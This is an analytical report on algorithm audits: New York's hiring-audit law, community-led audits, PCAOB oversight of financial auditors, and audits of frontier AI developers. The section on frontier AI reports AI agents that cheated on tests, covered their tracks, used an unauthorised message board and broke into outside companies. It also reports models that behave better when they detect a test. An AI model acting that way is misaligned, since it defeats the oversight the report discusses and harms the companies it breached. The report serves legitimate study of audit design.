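Weak audits replaced better ones in Gujarat, where many reputable firms cut back. It is harder to show that audits discourage regulators, journalists or courts. New York's published audits helped the law's critics, and AliExpress was fined despite yearly audits. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) nevertheless argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that current approaches can be actively harmful, because internal audits easily become "safety-washing" and standards written by industry undermine other efforts.

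People who accept much of this argument can still want to repair audits rather than abandon them. Better standards would make quality easier to judge, but only if they are specific, which the DNA software standard was not. Making auditors liable for negligent work would give them a reason to turn down clients who want an easy pass, but it might also make them say less. Fear of legal action may partly explain why the accounting firms would not judge platforms on matters under investigation. A liability rule would therefore have to cover unjustified silence as well as careless approval.

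Another reply is that even a poor audit creates a record. A company whose auditor mentioned a problem will find it hard to claim later that it did not know, and a lawyer in a discrimination case can use a low impact ratio whatever the auditor concluded. The AI Now Institute, an American policy research group that is critical of audits, accepts part of this point, noting that the impact assessments required by European data protection law leave documents that regulators can use to monitor companies. But this evidence concerns regulators. A plaintiff first has to obtain the audit, and a company that commissions one through its lawyers may try to keep it privileged.

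### Whether the system should exist

Fixing audits would not satisfy critics who think auditors arrive after the important decision. In 2023 AI Now argued that audits examine how well a system performs but not the business behind it. It quoted a FAccT paper in which Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald complained that the field's approach keeps people from asking "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?"

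AI Now also objected that audits shift work from companies to the public. When a law relies on outside researchers, they must find the harm, get the data and prove the case with far less money than the company has. The company can still dispute who counts as a researcher, call a request too burdensome or ask to review the paper before publication. Inviting people harmed by a system to take part may add to the burden, because they give their time while the company gains legitimacy and still makes the decisions.

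Companies can treat audits as a routine expense. At a congressional hearing in 2022, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce called prescriptive regulation premature and supported voluntary frameworks. AI Now feared that such procedures were displacing firm legal limits on what companies may do. It preferred inspections in which a regulator tests a company against a clear legal standard, as the Australian competition regulator did when it examined the ranking algorithm of the travel website Trivago.

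Health care shows the problem of purpose most clearly. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes software that American health systems used to choose patients for additional care by predicting what each patient would cost. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on comparably ill white patients, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Predicting something closer to medical need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who accepted cost as the target could have found the predictions accurate.

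Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who defined the problem, what would happen without the software, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. They would add these questions to existing assessments and leave the answers to legislators, courts and the public.

Their example also counts against the broadest form of AI Now's objection. The researchers who exposed the health software in 2019 were outsiders examining an algorithm, and they questioned its target. Evidence from outsiders has also helped to end systems, as with the visa algorithm, and AI Now itself says that third-party audits such as Gender Shades were pivotal in building opposition to harmful AI. The objection applies much better to audits that a company commissions or a law prescribes, because the auditor usually works from questions set in advance. New York's law, for example,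 requires an auditor to report impact ratios but not to consider whether employers should use the tool.

The claim that audits displace stricter rules is hard to test, because nobody can say which rules legislators would have passed without audits. The two can at least coexist, since the Digital Services Act requires yearly audits and also bans profiling-based advertising to minors. The complaint about burden has firmer support. For example, researchers had to search at length to find New York's hiring audits.

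### What community-led audits add

AI Now wanted communities to have the money and legal protection to investigate for themselves, but it doubted that taking part in an audit gives them any control. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to that doubt and differ widely in how much they let people decide.

One worry is that people without technical training can't judge these systems. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) studied 110 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Participants had to correctly answer two questions about how AI becomes biased, and then saw a worked example by a fictional social worker. Each assessed up to three of 13 government systems, such as software that ranks applicants for public housing, and rated the risk of a mistake from 1 to 5. They gave immigration fraud detection an average of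 4.33 and a system for renewable energy production 3.20, and their ratings broadly matched the researchers' view of how severe the harm would be. They were less consistent about remedies, since they didn't always want designers to prioritize the groups they thought a system might harm.

These results suggest that lay people can tell a dangerous use from a mild one. But the participants read short descriptions and never tested a working system, and the social worker's sample answers may have influenced theirs. They also answered the survey as individuals, without the backing of a community or any say over the questions.

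Workshops give participants more say. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) describes three workshops on search engines, with four, nine and eight people. The participants practised by checking TikTok against the Digital Services Act's rule that platforms must explain their recommendations in plain language. They then set their own standards before running searches. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a project with educators in Hawai‘i, found that local context affected which outputs people considered concerning and which auditing tools they needed.

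It remains unclear whether such groups find harms that experts miss. In *Queering the Audits*, published in November 2026, people at a conference spent 30 minutes assessing types of AI system for harm to queer communities. The researchers did not run a conventional audit of the same systems for comparison, and they warn that their worksheets may have steered groups towards similar findings. The cases were invented, so participants had no company to present a demand to.

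Audits with organised workers come closer to what AI Now had in mind. *FairFare* (2025) describes how researchers and a labour union in Colorado built a tool for collecting data from ride-hailing drivers. The researchers had a grant for community-led audits and approached the union in June 2023 without a fixed question. Over 18 months, they worked out together what to investigate and how. Collecting the job offers that drivers receive, for example, proved impractical because drivers would have had to screenshot each offer before it expired, usually within 15 to 30 seconds and often while driving. An academic team working alone might have discovered that only after asking drivers to try. By the time the paper appeared, labour organisers were using the finished tool.

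*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) describes a similar audit of Uber's pay and pricing. The researchers worked with drivers and Worker Info Exchange, a group that organises workers, lobbies and brings lawsuits. Drivers used their legal right to request the data Uber held about them. The team designed its analyses around what the drivers wanted to know, rather than starting from a standard fairness metric. Uber still influenced the evidence, because it had decided what to record about each driver and in what form.

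In both projects, somebody was ready to use the findings before the audit began. A union can use them in a campaign, and Worker Info Exchange can take them to court, so the auditors did not have to hope that a suitable forum would notice. That fits Birhane and colleagues' observation that audits have more effect when auditors work with the people a system has harmed. This arrangement does not remove the burden that AI Now complained of. *FairFare* needed a research grant, a year and a half of the union's time and drivers willing to hand over their data to learn things about pay that the platforms already knew.

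## Who audits the auditors: accreditation, review and the problem of regress

Drivers who help design an audit of their own pay can judge whether to trust it, but most people who rely on an audit had no part in it and know little about the auditor. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini tried to find out who was auditing algorithms and how well.

### The 2022 survey of the field

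The three researchers catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations and interviewed leaders in the field from that list, including Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA, the chief executive of Pymetrics and several companies' internal audit leads. They then sent a survey to all the organisations. 152 people replied, of whom 56 had taken part in an audit. Most respondents were American, and the researchers did not systematically seek out community groups that run their own audits.

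About 95% of respondents wanted the law to require audits, and 82% wanted it to require companies to disclose at least the key results. Only 1% thought existing regulation was sufficient. Respondents disagreed more about which systems the law should cover, with 53% wanting to require audits only for high-stakes systems and 42% for all systems. They were also almost evenly split on whether the law should define an audit or only provide standards. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit firm Parity, feared that "disingenuous businesses" would rush in if the law merely required "audits", while O'Neil feared that lawmakers would write too narrow a definition. New York's hiring law later gave some support to both fears, since it reduced an audit to a few ratios, which some auditors calculated from random numbers.

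Auditors often fell short of their own recommendations. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven supplied some documentation and four linked to results. In answer to another question, 41% said it was critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two auditors provided evidence of doing so. Sixty-five percent said they tested combinations of categories, such as race and sex together, but the researchers could not verify this. Just 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools, so outsiders would struggle to compare one auditor's results with another's.

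The missing links are weak evidence of bad practice, because the survey was anonymous and a link to a published audit would have identified the auditor. Several respondents also said that client agreements prevented them from sharing anything.

When respondents named the best auditors, O'Neil came first with nine mentions. Everyone named by more than one respondent had published at least one audit, which the researchers took as a sign that publishing does not reduce trust in an auditor. But publishing also makes people well known, and two of the other auditors named, Raji and Buolamwini, were running the survey.

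Auditors said their biggest obstacles were cost and companies that did not want an audit. Some companies' lawyers preferred not to know about a problem, because knowing could make the company liable. Even auditors with a willing client had little power. Of the 43 who answered, 65% could not get a commitment to fix problems within a set time, and 80% of auditors had recommended changes that nobody made.

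The researchers drew six recommendations from all this:

1. Companies that sell or use AI systems should have to undergo independent audits against clearly defined standards, and regulators should make sure that the findings lead to changes.
2. Companies should tell people when an algorithm is helping to make decisions about them, and give them a way to opt out or appeal.
3. The law should require disclosure of key findings so that other experts can review them. Anyone might be able to read them, as with food safety inspections, or only vetted people who ask, as with airline safety audits.
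4. Audits should take account of harm that has already happened, which requires a standard system for reporting incidents and a duty to respond.
5. The people most likely to be harmed should take part.
6. Someone should formally evaluate auditors and perhaps accredit them.

The first four recommendations had broad support, but accreditation did not, and 75 respondents ranked it last among 13 regulatory priorities. New York's law covers the first three recommendations, at least on paper, yet it produced audits of invented applicants. The recommendation to check the auditors is the one most directly aimed at that failure.

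### If the auditor needs checking, so does the checker

Evaluating auditors raises an old problem of regress. If people should not rely on a report by someone who may be mistaken or biased until somebody else has checked it, then every check needs another, because the checker may be mistaken or biased too. Nobody could then ever rely on a report. The "assessor's regress" that Metcalf and colleagues described concerns harms that an assessment may have missed. The regress described here also casts doubt on the findings an auditor did make.

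People usually need errors to be rare, but the regress argument assumes they need certainty. Suppose auditors wrongly pass 30 faulty hiring tools, and a reviewer catches two-thirds of those mistakes, leaving ten. A second reviewer who also catches two-thirds leaves three or four, which may be good enough. But if the second reviewer trained at the same firm as the first, uses the same method and overlooks the same faults, ten will remain no matter how many such reviewers follow. An extra layer of review is worth having only if it can catch errors the previous one missed.

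Any real arrangement has to stop somewhere, and each way of stopping relies on an assumption:

| Method | Where the checking stops | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Public oversight body | A regulator and the politicians above it | They want strict audits and will pay for inspectors |
| Accreditation | The body that approves auditors | Qualifications and procedures predict good work |
| Peer review | Other auditors | Auditors will criticise people who may later review them |
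| Random back-checks | A second measurement | An honest person can repeat the work, and a mismatch costs the auditor something |
| Liability | A court | Someone discovers the harm and can prove negligence |
| Competing auditors | The buyer or reader who compares them | That person wants an accurate audit more than a favourable one |
| Publication | Anyone who repeats the work | The evidence can be made public, and someone has the skill and a reason to use it |

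### The regulator of financial auditors

The oversight body with the longest public record is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after Enron collapsed. Every year it inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors select audits largely by risk and pick some at random, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. They examine parts of each selected audit and report a serious deficiency if the firm did not have enough evidence for the opinion it signed.

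Some evidence suggests that this helped. The new system reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor, their financial year and when inspections began. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used those differences to compare how share prices reacted to earnings news before and after oversight began. Investors responded more strongly afterwards, which suggests that they trusted the figures more, but this does not directly show that the accounts became more accurate.

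The inspection results themselves are harder to interpret. The table gives the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency:

| Inspection year | All firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |
| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* and *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. The 2025 figures come from Jha (2026), *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, and are based on inspections of 780 audits by 143 firms. Jha puts the 2024 rate for all firms at 38%.

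Ernst & Young's deficiency rate in inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) fell from 28% to 5% in a year. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the board for 12 years, puts the odds that the Big Four's overall improvement was due to chance at 1 in 14,000. Either the auditors improved in 2025 or the inspectors became more lenient, and Kramer suspects the inspectors did. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, had replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to shed staff.

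Firms see a draft of their inspection report and can privately ask the board to change it, then appeal to the SEC. In 2025 the four firms' reports all carried the same date. In 2026 the dates ran from 21 May to 22 July, with Ernst & Young's last. The board's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both came from Ernst & Young. Kramer thinks the spread of dates may mean that firms got findings removed, but acknowledges that this is speculation because the law keeps the whole process confidential.

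Some of the evidence counts against Kramer's theory. The Big Four's rate was 12% as recently as 2020, so 8% is less extraordinary than a comparison with 2023 suggests. Jha's figures, published after Kramer wrote, show an even steeper drop, from 52% to 18%, at annually inspected American firms outside the global networks. These firms presumably have less political influence than the Big Four. But a board that had become more lenient with everyone could produce the same pattern. The rate at foreign members of the global networks rose, from 24% to 26%. An international survey of audit regulators also recorded slightly more audits with problems in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

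The PCAOB warns in *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms* that the audits it picks are not a representative sample and that results are not necessarily comparable between years or firms. A change in how inspectors choose audits could therefore also change the deficiency rate. This is an example of the regress problem, because the rate depends on both the auditors and the inspectors, and readers have no independent measure of either.

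Restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts, are an incomplete check on audit quality. A company restates its accounts only after someone finds the error, and an auditor with too little evidence is less likely to find it. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, only one of 312 audits the board reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement, though that count evidently leaves out many of the 780. The center, which represents the audit profession, argues that a deficiency rarely means the accounts were wrong.

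Inspection also fails if auditors know what the inspectors will look at. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. The firm altered past audit work after receiving the stolen information and paid a $50 million penalty, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Accounting Today's *SEC charges former KPMG and PCAOB officials with ‘stealing’ inspection exam* reports that two of the board officials involved had left to work at KPMG, and that the SEC accused a third of leaking information while looking for a job there. The SEC also required KPMG to hire an independent consultant to assess its ethics and integrity controls, which added another layer of checking.

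The SEC did catch the scheme, so the second layer of oversight worked in that case. Such layers cost money and last only while politicians support them. The PCAOB's 2027 budget is $350 million (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Its enforcement actions fell by 27% in 2025, to 37 (Cornerstone Research, *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*). It has proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest audit firms to employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August 2026 it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). A new regulator for AI auditors would depend on the same politicians, and AI companies would have reasons to lobby them.

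### Cheaper ways to stop

American accountants used to review one another. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* explains that the 2002 law replaced that system with public inspections to try to restore investors' trust. Academic reviewers are usually anonymous, so they have less reason to go easy on each other, but they see only what authors submit. The audit of Pymetrics passed peer review at FAccT. Many people in that community then signed an open letter objecting that Pymetrics was marketing it as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit" even though the company had paid for the work and its staff had co-written the paper. The reviewers could assess the method, but they could not control how Pymetrics advertised the result.

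Back-checks, which Duflo and colleagues used in Gujarat, need much less trust in any institution, because the second measurer only has to have no stake in the first result. Nobody has to repeat every audit, either. Suppose an auditor gains $10,000 by passing a faulty tool. If a regulator repeats one audit in five, cheating stops paying once the penalty for getting caught exceeds $50,000. If it repeats only one in 50, the penalty has to exceed $500,000, which could bankrupt a small firm.

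Liability is a similar check, but it comes after someone has been harmed, and rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected. A careless auditor would be more likely to get caught if the law let applicants obtain the audit and the data behind it.

Competition between auditors can make audits less reliable, because a company can change auditors to get a more favourable opinion. Accountants call this *opinion shopping*, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* cites research on companies that did it to avoid a warning that they might not survive. Competition would help more if two auditors examined the same system and published separately, since each could then gain by exposing the other's mistakes. A client has no reason to pay for a second audit, so a regulator or a central fund would have to.

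Publishing an audit's evidence lets the people most eager to find fault check it. One journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the newsroom gives its method, data and code to the company it has audited, because the company has "a really big incentive to find something wrong". If the company finds nothing, readers have a good reason to believe the result without having to trust the journalist or the company. This is the best answer to the regress when the evidence can be public, but often it can't be, because job applications contain personal details and companies keep their source code secret.

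### What a meta-audit can replace

A meta-audit examines audits, auditors or those who enforce audit requirements. Researchers have searched employers' websites for audits that should be there, recalculated published ratios, and compared how different firms tested the same legal duty. Gerchick and colleagues' study of New York's reports and the State Comptroller's review of the city's enforcement are both meta-audits. So is the 2022 field scan, although it relied mainly on what auditors said about themselves.

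Researchers can largely replace peer review when auditors publish enough detail. They can also do some of an inspector's work without legal powers, such as noticing that an impact ratio exceeds 1 or that four employers have posted identical results. And they can judge a standard by comparing what it permits with what it is supposed to achieve, which an accreditation body might be reluctant to do with its own standard. Jin and colleagues made this comparison for DNA software.

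They cannot replace back-checks unless they can obtain the original data or test the same system. They also cannot make an auditor hand over working papers, order a company to repeat an audit, ban a dishonest firm or compensate anyone. The Comptroller had legal authority to examine the city's department, but even after that review, the department could decide what to do about the violations.

Meta-auditors also tend to see the better work in the field, because they depend on what companies and auditors are willing and allowed to publish. Kramer's analysis of the PCAOB, an informal meta-audit, has the same problem. Public figures showed that something had changed at the Big Four, but the documents that could explain the change are confidential.

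The regress also applies to meta-auditors. They choose their targets, some have campaigned for the laws they study, and they make mistakes. Readers can spot the mismatched figures in *Null Compliance* because the paper also reports its counts, so in this case publication served as another layer of review. But researchers, unlike an inspectorate, have no duty to return every year, so the next study of New York's audits depends on somebody wanting to do it and finding the money.

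### Should auditors need a licence?

Supporters of professional status for auditors think licensing would make them more competent, more ethical and better able to resist their clients. O'Neil worried in 2022 that some technically skilled auditors were so naive that a company could fool them with a narrow audit. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, argues that engineers understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, but that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*).

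A stronger argument for licensing is that it would protect auditors from client pressure. O'Neil told the 2022 researchers that an auditor who demanded disclosure would not get hired. A licence that obliged every auditor to disclose would solve this, because the client could not find one who would agree to keep the results private. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also argues that rules would protect careful auditors from rivals who undercut them.

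The claim about ethics is weaker, because membership of an established profession does not guarantee honesty. The SEC found that many audit professionals at KPMG had cheated on internal training exams by sharing answers. Licensing does at least allow a regulator to revoke a dishonest auditor's licence.

Critics reply that licensing would exclude the people who have found the most problems. ProPublica's journalists and the ACLU held no auditor's licence, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* describes audits by researchers and civil society as vital. Costanza-Chock and colleagues support some evaluation of auditors but share this worry and warn that accreditation could become a rubber stamp. The people who write the entrance requirements also help to define what auditing involves. Terzis and colleagues describe a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and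 venture capital. Requirements written in such a field would probably favour reviewing documents over creating fake accounts to see what a platform does.

Much of this conflict disappears if only auditors who sign legally required audits need a licence, while anyone may investigate and publish. European platform law already separates the two roles, with hired auditors under one article and vetted researchers under another. But licences tend to bring privileges. If lawmakers gave only licensed auditors access to data or protection from lawsuits, journalists and community groups would be unable to investigate in practice, even though the law allowed it.

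In 2026 accountants were already building such credentials. In July the accounting firm Aprio received accreditation to certify organisations against an international standard on AI governance (O'Bannon, 2026, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*). Such a certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, but a well-managed company can still sell a biased tool. In October the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. Quarterly retesting suits software that changes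 every few weeks better than a yearly audit does. But the accountants' own institute helps to run the scheme, and "business risk" need not include harm to people who are not customers.

Demand for such credentials is likely to grow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers plans from state and federal lawmakers, the executive branch and industry. Desai complains that a White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside assessment of AI developers' safeguards without saying who is qualified to do it. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of assessors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from a rule that kept unaccredited rivals out. Good auditors and mediocre incumbents both have a commercial reason to want such a rule, and customers cannot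 tell them apart until someone re-examines their work.

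## Outside audits of frontier AI developers

Schellman and its rivals hope to win work from frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. So far, specialist groups such as METR and Apollo Research have done much of the outside testing, under private agreements with the developers. In 2026 Illinois passed the first state law to require yearly audits of large developers, and six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors.

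### How a safety evaluation differs from a bias audit

An auditor of hiring software compares how often a tool selects people from different groups, whereas evaluators of a frontier model mostly ask what harm the model could do or help someone do. In a *dangerous capability* test, they measure how useful the model would be to someone with bad intentions, for instance how much of a network break-in it can complete. In a *safeguard* test, they try to bypass the developer's filters and the model's trained refusals to get that help. In an *alignment* test, they look for harmful behaviour that nobody asked for, such as deceiving the user.

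Outside evaluators need different versions of a model for different tests. When they measure a capability, they want the safeguards switched off, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. When they test the safeguards, they need the version that the public will use. A developer that supplies only one version therefore limits which questions they can answer.

Rare failures also matter more than averages. Suppose a filter stops 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack, whatever their wording. An attacker who tries 1,000 times would get through about ten times and may need only one success. A clean test result doesn't rule out rare failures. If evaluators run *n* representative trials and see no failure, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, the rate could still be 1%, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million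 uses.

The trials may also be unrepresentative. Some frontier models can detect a test, which weakens Cen and Alur's argument that a program, unlike a human recruiter, behaves the same way whether or not it is being audited. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2025 that models misbehaved less when they classified the situation as a test.

A frontier model can also do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing the models internally with reduced safeguards. The agents were trying to cheat on the test and cover their tracks, according to *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026), and they also breached at least one other company. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about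 700 had taken part in the attack.

Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions it had not noticed, from test environments it had mistakenly left open to the internet. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by the end of September Anthropic had disclosed four intrusions and Meta had disclosed a similar incident. An auditor who examined only products on sale would have missed all of these because the damage came from testing, a danger that auditors of résumé-screening software do not face.

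Evaluators have no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend, and that people disagree about which risks are important and how they might arise.

Other problems are familiar from audits of hiring software and online platforms. The limits that OpenAI set on the Hugging Face investigators resembled the negotiated scope of the Pymetrics audit. Criteria can be even harder to see than in those cases. In August 2026 the White House, together with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, reviewed a framework for vetting frontier models before release. The White House had no plans to publish the framework (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). If a developer announces that its model has passed such a review, customers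 will not know what passing required.

### The *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out a detailed plan for a better system. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, formerly worked at OpenAI and now works at AVERI, an organisation that OpenAI alumni founded to set standards for AI audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. The paper has more than 40 other authors, including Stephen Casper, who led the earlier study of auditors' access. Some work for METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions or the AI Underwriting Company, which carry out assessments or could gain from demand for them. Authors other than Brundage do not necessarily endorse every claim.

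The proposal defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors paid by the developer still count as third parties. Auditors would receive secure access to non-public information.

**Scope.** The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- people who deliberately misuse a model, for example in a cyberattack
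- unintended behaviour, such as a model that pursues the wrong goal or deletes important files
- theft of the model or of users' data
- social effects that emerge with use, such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm

For each kind, the auditor would check the company's claims and then compare its conduct with its own safety policies, the law and industry best practice. The comparisons with the law and best practice matter because a company can write a safety policy that is easy to follow.

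Auditors would examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions about safety. Brundage and colleagues want to avoid what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor tests one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might test a model with one system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and assume the result holds for a product with a different prompt. The following summer's incidents supported this part of the proposal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's failures involved test environments and monitoring as well as models, and testing only the finished model would not have revealed them.

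**Levels of assurance.** An audit report would state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much confidence it justifies:

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, with heavy reliance on what the company says | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More about risks across the company, with greater access and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
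| AAL-3 | More again, with fewer assumptions and a review of all relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The scale would make it harder for a company to present a narrow test as a thorough audit, as HireVue did. At the levels of the scale now available, auditors cannot rule out serious deception by the company. They can also be misled by honest mistakes. Before its review, Anthropic could have told an auditor in good faith that its test environments had no internet access, and an auditor who relied on that statement would have repeated the error.

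Brundage and colleagues would let developers pay their auditors, at least at first. They call for urgent work on alternatives that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine, and propose three safeguards in the meantime. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People moving between the industry and auditing would have to observe a cooling-off period.

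The disclosure rule would presumably cover shares, which are a larger temptation here than in most industries. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a report that OpenAI was seeking money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, an auditor's 0.001% stake would be worth $14 million. With disclosure, readers would know about the stake, but the auditor would still gain from a good report. Banning auditors from holding shares in the company they audit would be safer, although it might exclude former employees who cannot easily sell theirs.

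The cooling-off periods conflict with another of the proposal's aims, increasing the number of auditors quickly. Many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a frontier developer. A two-year wait, for example, would keep recent leavers out of auditing while their knowledge was most current. A shorter wait, or one that applied only to audits of their former employer, would exclude fewer of them.

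The standard terms might do more good sooner. Developers usually negotiate a separate contract with each outsider they give access to, and the public rarely sees these contracts. Developers can also strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Standard terms would prevent a developer from offering the contract to several auditors and choosing the one that asked for least, but somebody would have to write the terms and make developers accept them.

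A model can change within days, so to keep an audit current, each finding would come with a list of the assumptions behind it and would lapse when any of them stopped being true. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters, such as safety culture, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Software would monitor the parts that change fastest. This approach would avoid a weakness of New York's hiring audits, which remain valid for a year even if the vendor changes the tool.

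Under the proposal, auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking the company's. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The full report would go to its board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since a full report could help thieves steal a model, but outsiders could not recalculate the results the way Gerchick and colleagues recalculated New York's impact ratios. The proposal relies instead on public analyses of audit quality and on an oversight body for auditors, modelled on the PCAOB.

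Brundage and colleagues rely mainly on customers and insurers to get developers to take part. Governments could require an audit before they buy a system for a hospital or an army, and could make suppliers carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. An insurer that might have to pay for an accident has a reason to want an accurate audit, unlike the company it insures. That is an advantage over New York's reliance on job applicants. This approach works less well for a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover, or for harm that a model causes inside the company before it has any customers.

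### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The text is one page long, with a second page for signatures.

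Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its main provisions under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company should set up "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack into or access technical systems in unintended ways.
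2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The most important words are "operating as intended", because they let the company set the standard. If a developer designs a filter to catch half of all requests for help with hacking, and it does, an auditor who applied only this test would have to pass it. The accord does not require the auditor to judge whether what the developer intended was good enough, or whether the model is safe to release.

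The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also lets the companies choose what kind of outsider checks their controls. An accounting firm could review records of the controls, while a group such as METR could attack the model to see whether the controls responded. Either would apparently satisfy the third layer, but the results would not be comparable. The accord names no auditors and is not legally binding, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out.

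The eight design principles in *Frontier AI Auditing* give a more systematic way to see what is missing:

| Principle | What the accord provides |
|---|---|
| Coverage of all four kinds of risk | Partial: names weapons, cyberattacks and models that break into systems, but not social effects such as addiction |
| The whole organisation | Partial: covers training, internal controls and the board |
| Stated level of assurance | Nothing |
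| Deep and secure access | Nothing |
| Continuous assessment | Partial: the company monitors its models, but audits have no expiry date |
| Independent experts | The word "independent", with no rule on selection, payment or shares |
| Rigorous methods | Nothing |
| Clear reporting | Partial: the auditor reports to a board committee, with no duty to publish |

A company could fill any of these gaps in its contract with the auditor, and a one-page agreement could hardly have settled them all. Unlike many audit schemes, the accord does name a body that must respond to the findings. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from auditors would make such warnings harder to dismiss. But directors answer to the company's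 owners, who may prefer an early release to a safer one.

The signatories and the government understand the agreement differently. Trump compared it to a constitution, called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu reports that Amodei, who has argued for slowing the development of frontier models, told reporters the agreement was only "a start". The signatories accept in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law, which is consistent with Amodei's view.

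### The deadlines

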